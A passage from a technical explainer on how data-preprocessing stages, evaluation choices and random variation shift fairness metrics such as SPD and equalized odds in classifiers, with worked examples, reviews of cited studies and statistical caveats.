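Kumar and Rose then predicted deaths among hospital patients with heart failure, balancing racial and ethnic groups without using race as a model input. None of the methods consistently improved AUC within groups. With a cut-off of 0.5, upweighting and oversampling raised the true positive rate for some groups by up to 3 points in logistic regressions trained on data from a Boston hospital. This gain disappeared when they chose the cut-off to maximize accuracy on the training data. Other gains remained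 with that cut-off, including increases of up to 15 points in precision and recall for random forests trained on Stanford data.

Balancing group sizes can also change the balance of labels. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* describes randomly deleting members of the larger group in American mortgage data until both groups were the same size. This also changed the share of positive outcomes, to 24.17%, because the outcome was related to group membership. A model without the group column would also learn from a different mix of labels, so some of the change in its predictions could come from a shifted cut-off.

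## Do the effects of stages add up, and how far does fairness vary across pipelines?

The effects of individual stages often don't add up to their joint effect, because each stage's effect depends on the other stages in the pipeline. Fairness metrics can also vary widely across whole pipelines. In one experiment with 61,440 pipelines, the equalized odds difference ranged from 0 to 1, its lowest and highest possible values. No single preprocessing stage explained much of that range, which is probably due in large part to a few very small racial groups.

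### A worked case with two stages

Suppose a bank is considering two stages, A and B, and trains all four possible pipelines.

| Stages | SPD |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.12 |
| A | −0.02 |
| B | −0.10 |
| A and B | −0.05 |

Using both stages raises SPD by 0.07. To find out how much each contributes, the bank could remove one at a time from the full pipeline, as Biswas and Rajan did with the Kaggle pipelines:

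effect of A = −0.05 − (−0.10) = +0.05

effect of B = −0.05 − (−0.02) = −0.03

These effects sum to only +0.02. The bank could instead add each stage to a classifier with no other preprocessing, as Biswas and Rajan did in their single-stage tests. The effects are then +0.10 and +0.02, which sum to +0.12.

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the stages' separate effects, or 0.07 − 0.12 = −0.05. Summing the effects of adding each stage alone leaves the interaction out, while summing the effects of removing each stage one at a time counts it twice, so the two totals agree only if the interaction is zero.

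Stage B narrows the gap on its own but widens it when stage A is also applied. Two studies using the same data could therefore correctly report opposite effects for stage B if only one of them included stage A.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total exactly among the stages. To compute them, the bank adds the stages to the comparison one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each stage's effect. If A processes the data before B in the full pipeline, it still does so whenever both are included, regardless of which was added first.

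| | Effect of A | Effect of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A added first | +0.10 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| B added first | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.075 | −0.005 | +0.07 |

Each row sums to the total because the second step starts where the first one ended. Averaging gives each stage half of the interaction, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't show which stage "caused" it. Averaging can also hide a stage's effect, since B's Shapley value is close to zero even though B moves SPD by two or three points in either direction. The number of pipelines needed also grows quickly, from 32 for five stages to 1,024 for ten.

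When a study doesn't cover all combinations of stages, it can be unclear whether their effects add up. For example, in the German Credit pipeline with PCA and SelectKBest, the two effects add up exactly only if SelectKBest alone gives an SPD of −0.092. Biswas and Rajan don't report that figure, so we can't separate PCA's own effect from its interaction with SelectKBest.

### Why stages interact

The cut-off can make two stages interact in their effect on approvals even when their effects on scores add up exactly. Suppose A and B each add 0.03 to an applicant's score, and together they add 0.06. An applicant with a score of 0.45 reaches 0.48 with either stage and 0.51 with both, so she gets the loan only if the bank uses both. An applicant with a score of 0.48 gets the loan with either stage, and adding the second makes no difference to the decision.

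Each stage also changes the input to the stages after it. AllKNN, the undersampler in Biswas and Rajan's tests, deletes rows that have neighbours in the other class. Scaling the data first changes which rows are neighbours, and therefore which rows AllKNN deletes, while a scaler that runs afterwards calculates its averages from only the remaining rows.

Biswas and Rajan concluded that the fairness of stages "composes" into the fairness of the pipeline, because local and global fairness followed similar trends in most of the Adult pipelines. But when a pipeline has one stage, local and global fairness measure the same thing, so their agreement isn't evidence that the effects of several stages add up. Biswas and Rajan say the trends sometimes differed because the stage effect counts only altered predictions, but unaltered predictions cancel in the subtraction anyway, so leaving them out doesn't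 explain the difference.

### Offsetting one stage with another

If one stage favours the privileged group, a developer might try to compensate with a later stage that favours the unprivileged group. Biswas and Rajan tried this on German Credit with XGBoost and nearest neighbours. They undersampled the training data, added one of seven scalers and similar transformers, and measured the effect of adding it.

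| Added after undersampling | XGBoost: SPD | EOD | AOD | ERD | Nearest neighbours: SPD | EOD | AOD | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaler | 0.001 | 0.021 | −0.016 | −0.073 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.059 |
| Min-max scaler | −0.006 | 0.031 | −0.029 | −0.120 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.096 | −0.050 |
| Max-abs scaler | −0.036 | 0.005 | −0.059 | −0.128 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.075 | −0.078 |
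| Robust scaler | 0.051 | 0.082 | 0.025 | −0.113 | 0.052 | 0.074 | 0.056 | −0.036 |
| Row normaliser | −0.014 | −0.056 | 0.012 | 0.135 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.134 |
| Quantile transformer | 0.011 | 0.062 | −0.020 | −0.165 | 0.077 | 0.104 | 0.078 | −0.052 |
| Power transformer | −0.029 | 0.011 | −0.055 | −0.132 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.036 |

For nearest neighbours, the paper's text mostly matches the signs of the effects. Biswas and Rajan say that undersampling favoured the privileged group and that the min-max scaler offset this best. The scaler has the largest positive effect on SPD, EOD and AOD, but neither the largest positive nor the largest negative effect on ERD.

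For XGBoost, the text contradicts itself. It states that undersampling favoured the privileged group and that the remedy was therefore a transformer that also favours the privileged group, which would make the bias worse. Biswas and Rajan name the row normaliser as the most successful, but if undersampling favoured the privileged group, the robust scaler should have worked best on SPD, EOD and AOD.

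More likely, undersampling favoured the *unprivileged* group, which would fit the paper's remark elsewhere that German Credit pipelines tended to favour that group after sampling. The row normaliser would then be the only transformer that moves EOD in the right direction, although the max-abs scaler would still do better on SPD and AOD. The mistake is probably in the text, because the numbers are consistent with each other. In every row, the ERD effect equals twice the difference between the AOD and EOD effects, apart from rounding.

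The row normaliser has another drawback with XGBoost. Its effects on EOD and AOD imply that it changed the gap in true positive rate by −0.056 and the gap in false positive rate by +0.080. Relative to the privileged group, qualified people in the unprivileged group lost approvals while unqualified people gained them, which a bank is unlikely to want from a bias correction.

The experiment shows that one stage can offset another's effect on fairness, but not that developers can plan this by measuring each stage separately. The effects in the table come from pipelines that already included undersampling, so adding them to the earlier metric gives the final one by definition. A developer who had measured each scaler without undersampling could predict the result only if the stages didn't interact.

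The nearest-neighbour results are also easier to believe than the XGBoost ones, because all seven transformers change distances and all seven raised SPD for nearest neighbours. Four of the seven shouldn't have affected XGBoost's splits, so the search for the best transformer there was partly among chance results. The bank could also leave out the undersampling.

### Running every combination

Simson and colleagues studied the stages together rather than one at a time, using multiverse analysis, which means running every combination of a set of reasonable choices and studying all the results. The study is part of Simson's doctoral thesis, *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (2026), which explains that psychologists introduced the method in response to findings that other researchers couldn't reproduce. People who analyse the same data can reach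 different answers because each makes many small choices. In one experiment the thesis describes, 61 analysts examined whether players with dark skin were more likely to get a red card than players with light skin. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players with dark skin) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

Simson and colleagues applied the idea to predicting who has public health insurance, such as Medicaid, among Americans under 65 with a yearly income below $30,000. They used race as the protected attribute and varied nine decisions.

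| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Columns to exclude | none; race; sex; both |
| Racial groups to exclude from training | none; the smallest; the two smallest; all but the two largest; "some other race" |
| Scaling | no; yes |
| Age | unchanged; bins of 10 years; three or four equally large groups |
| Income | unchanged; bins of $10,000; three or four equally large groups |
| Encoding of ordered categories | one-hot; integers |
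| Classifier | logistic regression; random forest; gradient boosting; elastic net |
| Stratification of the train-test split | none; by outcome; by race; by both |
| Cut-off | score of 0.5; lowest 10% of scores; lowest 25% of scores |

The options combine into 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 pipelines. Stratifying the split by race keeps each racial group's share about the same in the training and test sets. The two percentage cut-offs simulate a programme with a limited budget. With the 10% option, the pipeline predicts "no coverage" for the tenth of people with the lowest scores and "coverage" for everyone else.

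Whether "coverage" is the favourable prediction depends on how the programme uses it, but the results are the same either way. If the labels are swapped, each group's true positive rate becomes 1 minus its old false positive rate, and its false positive rate becomes 1 minus its old true positive rate. The two gaps between groups therefore trade values, and the larger one stays the same.

Performance varied less than fairness. Accuracy ranged from 0.419 to 0.722 and F1 from 0 to 0.598, but most pipelines had similar F1 scores. The equalized odds difference, which is higher when a model is less fair, had a correlation of 0.192 with accuracy and 0.149 with F1. More accurate pipelines therefore tended to be slightly less fair, but accuracy accounted for under 4% of the variation in the equalized odds difference. Simson and colleagues see this as an opportunity to improve fairness without giving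 up performance.

That is a fair reading, with two cautions. First, the accuracy figures form three clusters that largely follow the choice of cut-off, so the overall correlation can miss a trade-off within a cluster. There was a slight trade-off with balanced accuracy. Second, a pipeline that never predicts coverage has an equalized odds difference of 0, but its F1 is also 0.

### Which decisions explain the variation?

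To compare the decisions, Simson and colleagues used functional analysis of variance (FANOVA), which divides the variance of a metric among the decisions and their interactions. In the two-stage example, SPD averages −0.035 in the two pipelines with stage A and −0.110 in the two without it. This difference accounts for 90% of the total variance across the four pipelines. The averages with and without B are −0.075 and −0.070, a difference that accounts for 0.4%. The interaction between A and B accounts for the remaining 10%.

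B's share is only 0.4% because its two effects, +0.02 and −0.03, nearly cancel in the averages. Part of its influence appears under the interaction instead. The shares also don't show direction, so a developer can't tell from them which option is fairer.

With nine decisions there are 511 possible effects: nine decisions alone and 502 interactions. These are the ten largest:

| Effect on the equalized odds difference | Share of variance |
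|---|---|
| Stratification of the split | 0.375 |
| Cut-off × stratification | 0.313 |
| Cut-off | 0.081 |
| Cut-off × excluded columns × classifier × stratification | 0.008 |
| Cut-off × classifier × stratification | 0.007 |
| Cut-off × classifier × income binning | 0.007 |
| Classifier × income binning | 0.007 |
| Excluded columns × classifier | 0.006 |
| Classifier × income binning × scaling | 0.006 |
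| Cut-off × income binning | 0.005 |

The first three explain 77% of the variance, and none of them involves an ordinary preprocessing stage. Scaling and income binning appear only in small interactions, so a developer who tested scaling with just one classifier and one way of binning income would learn little about its effect in the other pipelines.

The 501 effects outside the top ten together explain about 18%, more than twice as much as the cut-off alone. Some of this presumably comes from preprocessing and some from seed noise, but the ten largest shares don't show how much comes from each, so it would be too strong to say that preprocessing hardly matters.

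The share that each decision explains depends on the options tested as well as on the decision itself. The cut-off options differ widely, since two of them fix the share of people predicted to have coverage at 90% or 75%. If the options had been scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the cut-off would probably have explained less and everything else more. Simson and colleagues studied a single task, so they make no general claims about which decisions matter most.

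A random 1% of the pipelines, about 600, gave nearly the same importance values as the full set, with an average correlation of 0.996. But that figure mostly reflects the few large effects. The correlation between the rankings of the effects was only 0.529, rising to 0.937 with 20% of the pipelines. A small sample can therefore identify the split and the cut-off as important, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether scaling matters more than encoding.

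### How much of the range comes from tiny groups?

It is odd that the way of splitting the data should matter more than the classifier. Stratification makes the training and test sets more alike, but in a large dataset a random split already makes them similar, except for very small groups. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data, and the two smallest together made up 0.33%. In a test set of 30,000, that would be about three people and about 100 people.

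The main analysis compared nine racial groups. The study used Fairlearn's code, which measures each gap as the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's rate. One tiny group can therefore determine the result, even if the others are all similar.

Suppose the smallest group has only one person with coverage in the test set. The group's true positive rate is then either 1 or 0, depending on whether the model predicts coverage for that person. The table shows the resulting gap in true positive rate for two cut-offs, with invented rates for the other groups.

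| Cut-off | Rates in the other groups | Gap if the one prediction is right | Gap if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% of scores | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Score of 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the 10% cut-off, one person can move the metric from nearly its best value to nearly its worst. This could explain a result that Simson and colleagues call surprising. The 10% cut-off produced the least fair pipelines when they stratified the split by outcome, but the fairest on average with the other three kinds of split. This pattern would appear if the only covered member of a tiny group had a low score in one test set but not in the others.

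The upper end of the range is stronger evidence. An equalized odds difference of exactly 1 requires a rate of 0 in one group and 1 in another, which an ordinary classifier would almost never produce with hundreds of covered and uncovered people in every group.

The group's true positive rate is undefined (0 divided by 0) if nobody from the group in the test set has coverage. In an example in Fairlearn's current documentation, such a group gets a rate of 0, which creates a large gap if the other groups have high rates. Older Fairlearn documentation instead describes a default that treats the largest label present as the positive one, so the result may depend on the version.

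Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, counted how many combinations of true and false positives and negatives leave a rate undefined. The true positive rate is undefined in 4 of the 20 possible combinations for a group of three people, and in 101 of 176,851 for a group of 100. The combinations aren't equally likely, but the problem shrinks as groups grow.

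Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest also exaggerates differences on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed this in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, using simulations that divided about 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups. The measured gap was too large even when the model performed equally well for every group, and the exaggeration grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

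Even one small group can produce a measured gap when the model treats all groups the same. Suppose the underlying true positive rate is 0.80 in every group, and all the groups are large except one with five covered members. That group's measured rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It will be 13 percentage points away from 0.80 on average, so the measured gap will average about the same.

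Lum and colleagues also give an example from Adult, where the smallest racial group makes up 0.9% of the test set and the smallest age group 0.1%. They measured the variance of true positive rates between groups instead of the largest gap. The usual calculation indicated clear differences by race and by age, but after they corrected for sampling error, the data were also compatible with no difference.

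Simson and colleagues repeated their whole analysis with five other random seeds, and both the range and the importance of the decisions were very similar. A single unlucky split is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but tiny groups still could. Each new seed puts different people in the test sets, but the four kinds of split can again differ in what happens to the few members of the smallest group. The stratification share measures how much the results differ between splits, so it could stay similar across seeds even if a different split were the worst each time.

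Tiny groups therefore probably account for the highest values and for much of the importance of the split, but the exact proportion can't be calculated from the published shares. Repeating the decomposition using only groups with, say, at least 100 covered and 100 uncovered people in the test set would test this directly. The real differences between larger groups would remain, and preprocessing might explain a larger share of them.

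In the follow-up *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) combined multiverse analysis with conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible outcomes for each person instead of a single prediction. They concluded that designing and evaluating models for fairness should include measures of uncertainty.

### One model, 28 evaluations

In a second study, Simson and colleagues left each trained model and its predictions unchanged and varied only the evaluation. They made three choices:

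- whether to compare all racial groups separately, or White people with everyone else
- whether to keep racial groups in the test set if the pipeline had excluded them from training
- whether to use the full test set or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles County or only US citizens.

This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations per model and about 1.7 million values in total, with an average of 0.339. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest values differed by at least 0.9. For 5.80%, the values ranged from 0 to 1, so the same predictions could look perfectly fair or completely unfair.

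Simson and colleagues looked more closely at two models. One had a typical amount of variation and an equalized odds difference of 0.638 under the first study's evaluation. The other varied more and had a difference of 1. Both could reach 0 under a different evaluation.

The 94.51% figure needs some care because it depends on the most extreme of the 28 results. Restricting the test set to one county or region makes small groups even smaller, so a few unusual predictions in one subset can produce most of the spread. A value of exactly 0 is suspicious for the same reason as a value of exactly 1. Large groups would rarely have identical true positive and false positive rates unless everyone got the same prediction, but a subset with very few people, or with only one racial group left, could easily produce a 0.

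But the choice of evaluation can also hide a real difference in a group that is large enough to measure. Suppose a model correctly identifies these people as having coverage:

| Group | People with coverage | Correctly identified | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |
| Second group | 800 | 624 | 0.78 |
| Third group | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

Comparing the three groups separately gives a gap of 0.30. Merging the second and third groups replaces the third group's rate of 0.50 with a combined rate of 0.75, which reduces the gap to 0.05. Leaving the third group out of the test set instead reduces the gap to 0.02. In either case, the model still misses half of the third group's covered members. In the actual study, merging the minority groups consistently hid differences in how the models treated them.

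### Fairness hacking

Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for changing the evaluation to make a discriminatory model look fair. The name follows "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff had already used "fairness hacking" for calculating several fairness metrics and reporting only the most flattering. Simson and colleagues show that a developer can make a model look fair without switching metrics, because the same metric can give very different results for different groupings or subsets of people.

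The term suggests an intention to deceive, but the same thing can happen without one. A developer might merge small groups to protect people's privacy, or test a model in one city because only that city's data are available. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell whether the developer meant to deceive.

Developers have no neutral way to treat a very small group either. If they report it separately, a few predictions can decide the result. If they merge it with other groups or leave it out, harm to its members can disappear from the metric. Simson and colleagues analyzed the exclusion of groups because it is common practice, but they strongly discourage it.

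They propose multiverse analysis as a defence. An auditor or other outside party could ask for the results of all 28 evaluations instead of one the developer picked. This takes little compute, because nobody has to retrain the model. A dishonest developer could use the same results to find the evaluation with the best score, so the defence works only if the developer has to publish all the results.

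## Why can a small change move a fairness metric so far, and how much is chance?

A small change in data preparation can move a fairness metric a long way if many people score close to the cut-off and a larger share of one group than the other scores there. Accuracy may hardly change, because predictions near a cut-off of 0.5 are right only about half the time anyway. Chance can also move a metric just as far. On a dataset as small as German Credit, an effect of two or three percentage points from one preprocessing stage, measured on a single train-test split, could easily be chance.

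### Crowding near the cut-off

Suppose a bank tests a pipeline on 500 people from each group, and a different scaler raises everyone's score by 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.50, predictions change only for people who had scored between 0.48 and 0.50.

| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring between 0.48 and 0.50 | 10 | 60 |
| Rise in approval rate | 2 points | 12 points |

SPD rises by 10 points. If both groups had 60 people in that range, SPD would stay the same.

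More generally, let d be the small amount by which a stage shifts a group's scores, and f the share of the group per unit of score at the cut-off. The group's approval rate then changes by about f × d, so

change in SPD ≈ f(unprivileged) × d(unprivileged) − f(privileged) × d(privileged)

In the example, f is 0.12/0.02 = 6 for the unprivileged group and 0.02/0.02 = 1 for the privileged group. The gap can also move when both groups have the same f, if the preprocessing stage shifts one group's scores more than the other's. Imputation can do this when one group has more missing values.

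### Why accuracy can stay the same

If an applicant has a probability p of being qualified, approving instead of refusing them changes the expected number of correct predictions by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. At p = 0.49, the change is −0.02. The 70 newly approved people therefore reduce the expected number of correct predictions by about 1.4 in 1,000, which is too few to notice. With a cut-off near 0.3, approving 70 more people would reduce it by about 28.

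Accuracy can even stay exactly the same. For example, a second model for the 200 invented applicants from the first section could approve the same people plus ten more unprivileged applicants, five of them qualified.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged, qualified and approved | 32 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Unprivileged, unqualified and approved | 12 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Accuracy in each group | 80% | 80% |
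| SPD | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| EOD | −0.10 | +0.03 |

One task can have many models that are about equally accurate. Researchers call this "model multiplicity", and they call the collection of such models the "Rashomon set". *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) notes that these models often differ substantially in fairness. Two models that each predict a yes-or-no outcome with 80% accuracy can disagree about as many as 40% of applicants, because each may be wrong about a different 20%. People who try different preprocessing stages can find such models, often without meaning to.

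Multiplicity can allow a developer to find a less discriminatory model that is just as accurate, as the investigators of Upstart's lending model hoped to do. It also means that some applicants refused under one model would have been approved under another. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes the view that using a single model from a set of equally accurate models is arbitrary towards these applicants. One proposed remedy is to combine the predictions of many models. Another proposal is for each lender to pick a model from the set at random, so that lenders don't all refuse the same people.

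### The standard error of a gap

So far the changes have been real properties of the models. A measured gap also depends on who happens to be in the test set. The standard error says how much it would typically vary between test sets of the same size. For SPD, with approval rates r and group sizes n, it is

√( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

A 30% test set from German Credit has about 93 women and 207 men. If the pipeline approves 70% of each, the standard error is

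√(0.21/93 + 0.21/207) ≈ 0.057

A pipeline that treats women and men identically would therefore show an SPD beyond ±0.11 in about one test set in 20. In Adult, a 30% test set has nearly 10,000 people, so the standard error is below 0.01.

The other metrics use only part of each group. If 70% of each group are good risks, and the pipeline approves 80% of the good risks and 47% of the bad ones, the standard errors on German Credit are:

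| Metric | Standard error |
|---|---|
| SPD | 0.057 |
| EOD | 0.060 |
| AOD | 0.064 |
| ERD | 0.128 |

Biswas and Rajan found that stage effects were less stable on German Credit and Titanic than on the much larger Adult and Bank Marketing datasets, as the formula predicts. They also found that ERD was the least stable metric, and suggested that this was because most of the pipelines were optimised for accuracy and precision. A simpler explanation is that AOD averages two gaps, while ERD in effect subtracts one from the other without halving the result. The two gaps come from different people, so their sampling errors are independent and ERD's standard error is twice AOD's.

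### Comparing two pipelines on the same people

If the bank tested two pipelines on different people, the standard error of the difference in SPD would be √(0.057² + 0.057²), or 0.081. Testing both on the same people is far more precise, because only people whose predictions differ between the pipelines contribute to the difference.

Let c be the share of a group whose prediction changes in either direction, and m the net change in its approval rate. The standard error of the stage effect is then

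√( (c₁ − m₁²)/n₁ + (c₂ − m₂²)/n₂ )

In the German Credit pipeline with SelectKBest, 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men lost the favourable prediction, which gave a stage effect of +0.025. On one split that is about one woman and seven men. If nobody's prediction changed in the other direction, the standard error is

√( (0.011 − 0.011²)/93 + (0.036 − 0.036²)/207 ) ≈ 0.017

Without pairing, the bank would need about 23 times as many people for the same precision. Even with pairing, the effect is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to +0.06.

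Women are 31% of the borrowers. If SelectKBest took favourable predictions from women and men at the same rate, then about 24% of the time, at most one of the eight people affected would be a woman. A single split is therefore weak evidence that this stage favours women.

The standard error of 0.017 is also a minimum. If 10% of predictions changed in each group, with most of the changes cancelling out, it would be about 0.04. Averaging over ten splits reduces the standard error, but by less than if the splits were independent, because all ten reuse the same 1,000 borrowers. If the same borrowers were affected every time, no number of splits could bring it below about 0.009.

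PCA and SelectKBest together moved SPD by 0.122, which is harder to attribute to chance. If they changed 20% of predictions in each group, the standard error on one split would be about 0.056, so 0.122 would be a little over two standard errors.

### How much do results vary between splits?

A new split changes the training data as well as the test set. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) ran 10,000 trials, each training a new classifier on a random sample of 1,000 people, the same number as in the German Credit dataset. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds varied widely from sampling alone.

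In 2019, Friedler and colleagues compared bias-reduction methods and found high variability between splits. Schelter and colleagues suggested that this might be an artefact of not tuning the baseline classifiers' settings. They couldn't reproduce the original results directly, partly because the splits had no fixed random seeds, but they saw similar variability with default settings. They then ran 1,344 experiments on German Credit with 16 seeds, combining logistic regression and decision trees with bias-reduction methods. In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and made fairness vary less.

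Tuning can remove the variation that comes from a badly fitted classifier, but not the variation that comes from a small test set. Schelter and colleagues tested on 20% of the data, or 200 people. With an approval rate of 70%, the standard error of SPD is 0.07 however good the classifier is. This error falls to about 0.05 if the classifier approves 90% of applicants, so a tuned model might also look more stable simply because it refuses fewer people.

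How the data is split can affect results more than other random choices. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), which generates artificial tables for training fairer classifiers, found much more variation between splits than between repeated runs of the generator on one split. It therefore used three splits with one run each. That is a sensible use of computing time, but three splits give only a rough idea of how much results vary between splits.

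### Random choices during training

A fairness metric can change between training runs even when the data, split and pipeline stay the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times to predict high incomes, using one fixed split of American census data. They measured fairness as the average of the absolute gaps between women and men in true and false positive rates. This average varied a lot between runs, while F1 stayed comparatively stable.

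The runs differed in the network's random starting weights and in the order of the training rows, which was randomized again for each epoch (one pass through the data). To separate the two effects, Ganesh and colleagues held one fixed, varied the other, and compared how the fairness metric rose and fell from epoch to epoch. The metric followed nearly the same pattern in runs with the same data order but different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.04 when the starting weights were the same and the data order varied.

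The rows a model saw most recently in training influence it most, so stopping one epoch later can change the measured fairness gap. Ganesh and colleagues controlled the gap by rearranging the rows in a final epoch, with little effect on overall accuracy. They suggest measuring fairness after many epochs of a single run as a substitute for many runs, since this takes less computation.

Women with high incomes were the smallest combination of group and label in the training data. The share of them whose predictions changed was almost twice as high as in any other combination. The true positive rate of a rare group can therefore change while overall performance appears stable.

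These results apply to neural networks trained in small steps. Ordinary regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so the order of the rows shouldn't matter if the software finds it. A random forest doesn't depend on row order in this way either, though its results also vary with the random seed.

Changing the random seed doesn't always change a fairness metric. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) repeated a bias correction for an early-warning system with 20 seeds, and every group metric for gender and residency was identical each time. For age, results varied only for the smallest group, with 778 people, and its false positive rate stayed within a range of 0.005. Large groups reduce noise but wouldn't make results exactly identical, so the seed probably played little part in those calculations. A seed test measures only the variation from steps that use the seed, so identical results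 across seeds don't show how the metric would change with other people in the data.

### When instability becomes a real gap

Instability during training can also create a lasting difference between groups. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the expected gap in error rates into three differences:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available columns. Bias (B) is the error from a type of model that doesn't fit the group well. Variance (V) is the error from predictions that change with the training sample. If a group has too few rows, its predictions may be unstable and therefore wrong more often, whichever training sample the developer draws. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting more rows when variance causes the gap, and more informative columns when noise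 does.

They add that noise cancels when comparing two models, which would make stage effects easier to interpret. The cancellation is exact for squared error. For yes-or-no predictions, their formula weights the noise by how often a model makes the best possible prediction, so some of it can remain.

### How many predictions are close to arbitrary?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often a person's prediction depends on the training sample. They drew 101 random samples with replacement from the training rows, trained a model on each, and applied all the models to the same test people. They repeated this for ten splits. Self-consistency is the probability that two of the models agree about a person:

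self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are how many of them predict each outcome. If 91 of 101 models approve an applicant and 10 refuse, self-consistency is 0.82. It is about 0.5 when the models split evenly.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority on each of them. Nearly a quarter of defendants were close to 0.5, so their predictions were essentially arbitrary. These figures imply that any two of the forests would disagree about roughly 20% of defendants or more, although all the forests came from the same pipeline. A new sample of rows changes more than a new seed does, but someone who saw 20% of predictions change after adding a preprocessing stage could easily attribute that to the stage.

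The average gaps were small. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the false positive rate averaged 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a difference of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.8. Cooper and colleagues found near-equality in almost all their tasks, including mortgage datasets with 244,107 and 576,978 rows. Adult was one of two exceptions, with false negative rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. They conclude that many reported fairness violations come from studying too few models.

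Cooper and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the models vote and the system declines to predict when self-consistency is below 0.75. On Adult, this reduced the gap in false negative rates from 6.3 to 4.1 points, but the system declined to predict for men much more often than for women. A version that first averaged groups of models declined less often and left a gap of 5.8 points. With random forests on COMPAS, the simple version would decline to predict almost half of the cases, leaving them for someone else to decide. Cooper and colleagues mention later work by Ko and colleagues, who found that combining deep neural networks can also improve fairness.

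The study is strong evidence against trusting a gap measured on one model, but its "close to fair" finding describes averages across models. A court or bank normally uses one model, and that model's errors are the ones that affect people. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models had very different error rates for the groups. Equal error rates also don't imply equal approval rates, so their results don't establish whether SPD is small.

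### An audit that changes with the seed

Random variation can also change which method a developer chooses. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits that compare an ordinary classifier with four bias-reduction methods and recommend one. Tomar ran the audits on four American census tasks, with 28 splits and five seeds for each, and used four different criteria to choose the method.

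When Tomar kept all the race and sex labels and compared two seeds, the recommendation differed in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding some or all of the labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, so those changes may reflect chance rather than the missing labels.

Tomar warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The comparisons with hidden labels used the same sampled rows, while a new seed also drew different rows. The 53.8% therefore measures the effect of rerunning the whole audit. A baseline with fixed rows would be lower, and some of the missing-label settings might exceed it. The results still support the claim that hiding labels usually changed the recommendation less than a complete rerun did. The audits also kept the true labels for measuring the gaps and choosing a method, so a real audit with missing labels would have less certain measurements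 too.

The setting with no labels at all seemed to be an exception, with changes in 60.2% of comparisons, partly because an alphabetical rule decided between identical models. Two of the bias-reduction methods need labels to do anything, so without them they produced exactly the same results as the ordinary classifier. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar found the same problem in a measure of harm. When a bias-reduction method narrowed the gap by race or by sex, it made matters worse for groups defined by both in 69.9% of cases. But two ordinary classifiers that differed only in their random seed met the same definition of harm 55.0% of the time, so most of the 69.9% could arise without any bias-reduction method.

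### What an experiment needs to isolate a stage effect

Averaging repeated runs is common. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), for example, applied each bias-reduction method 20 times, with a new random 70/30 split each time, and averaged the metrics. An average alone doesn't show whether a stage did more than a new seed would have done. An experiment that can tell the difference needs the following:

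- both pipelines use the same training rows and the same test people within each run
- the experimenter repeats the comparison over several splits, and over several seeds within each split, to measure the two kinds of variation separately
- the experimenter also compares the unchanged pipeline with itself under different seeds, which shows how large an "effect" seed noise alone produces
- the results include the number of people in each group whose prediction changed, as well as the uncertainty of the stage effect.

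Giving both pipelines the same seed helps, but it doesn't make their random choices identical. If a stage removes columns, a random forest with the same seed still picks from a different set of columns, which is why comparing a pipeline with itself matters. Biswas and Rajan's scaler tests give a rough idea of this noise. Scalers that should have left XGBoost's splits unchanged still appeared to affect fairness. The SelectKBest effect of +0.025, measured in a different pipeline with a different classifier, lies within the range of those apparent effects.

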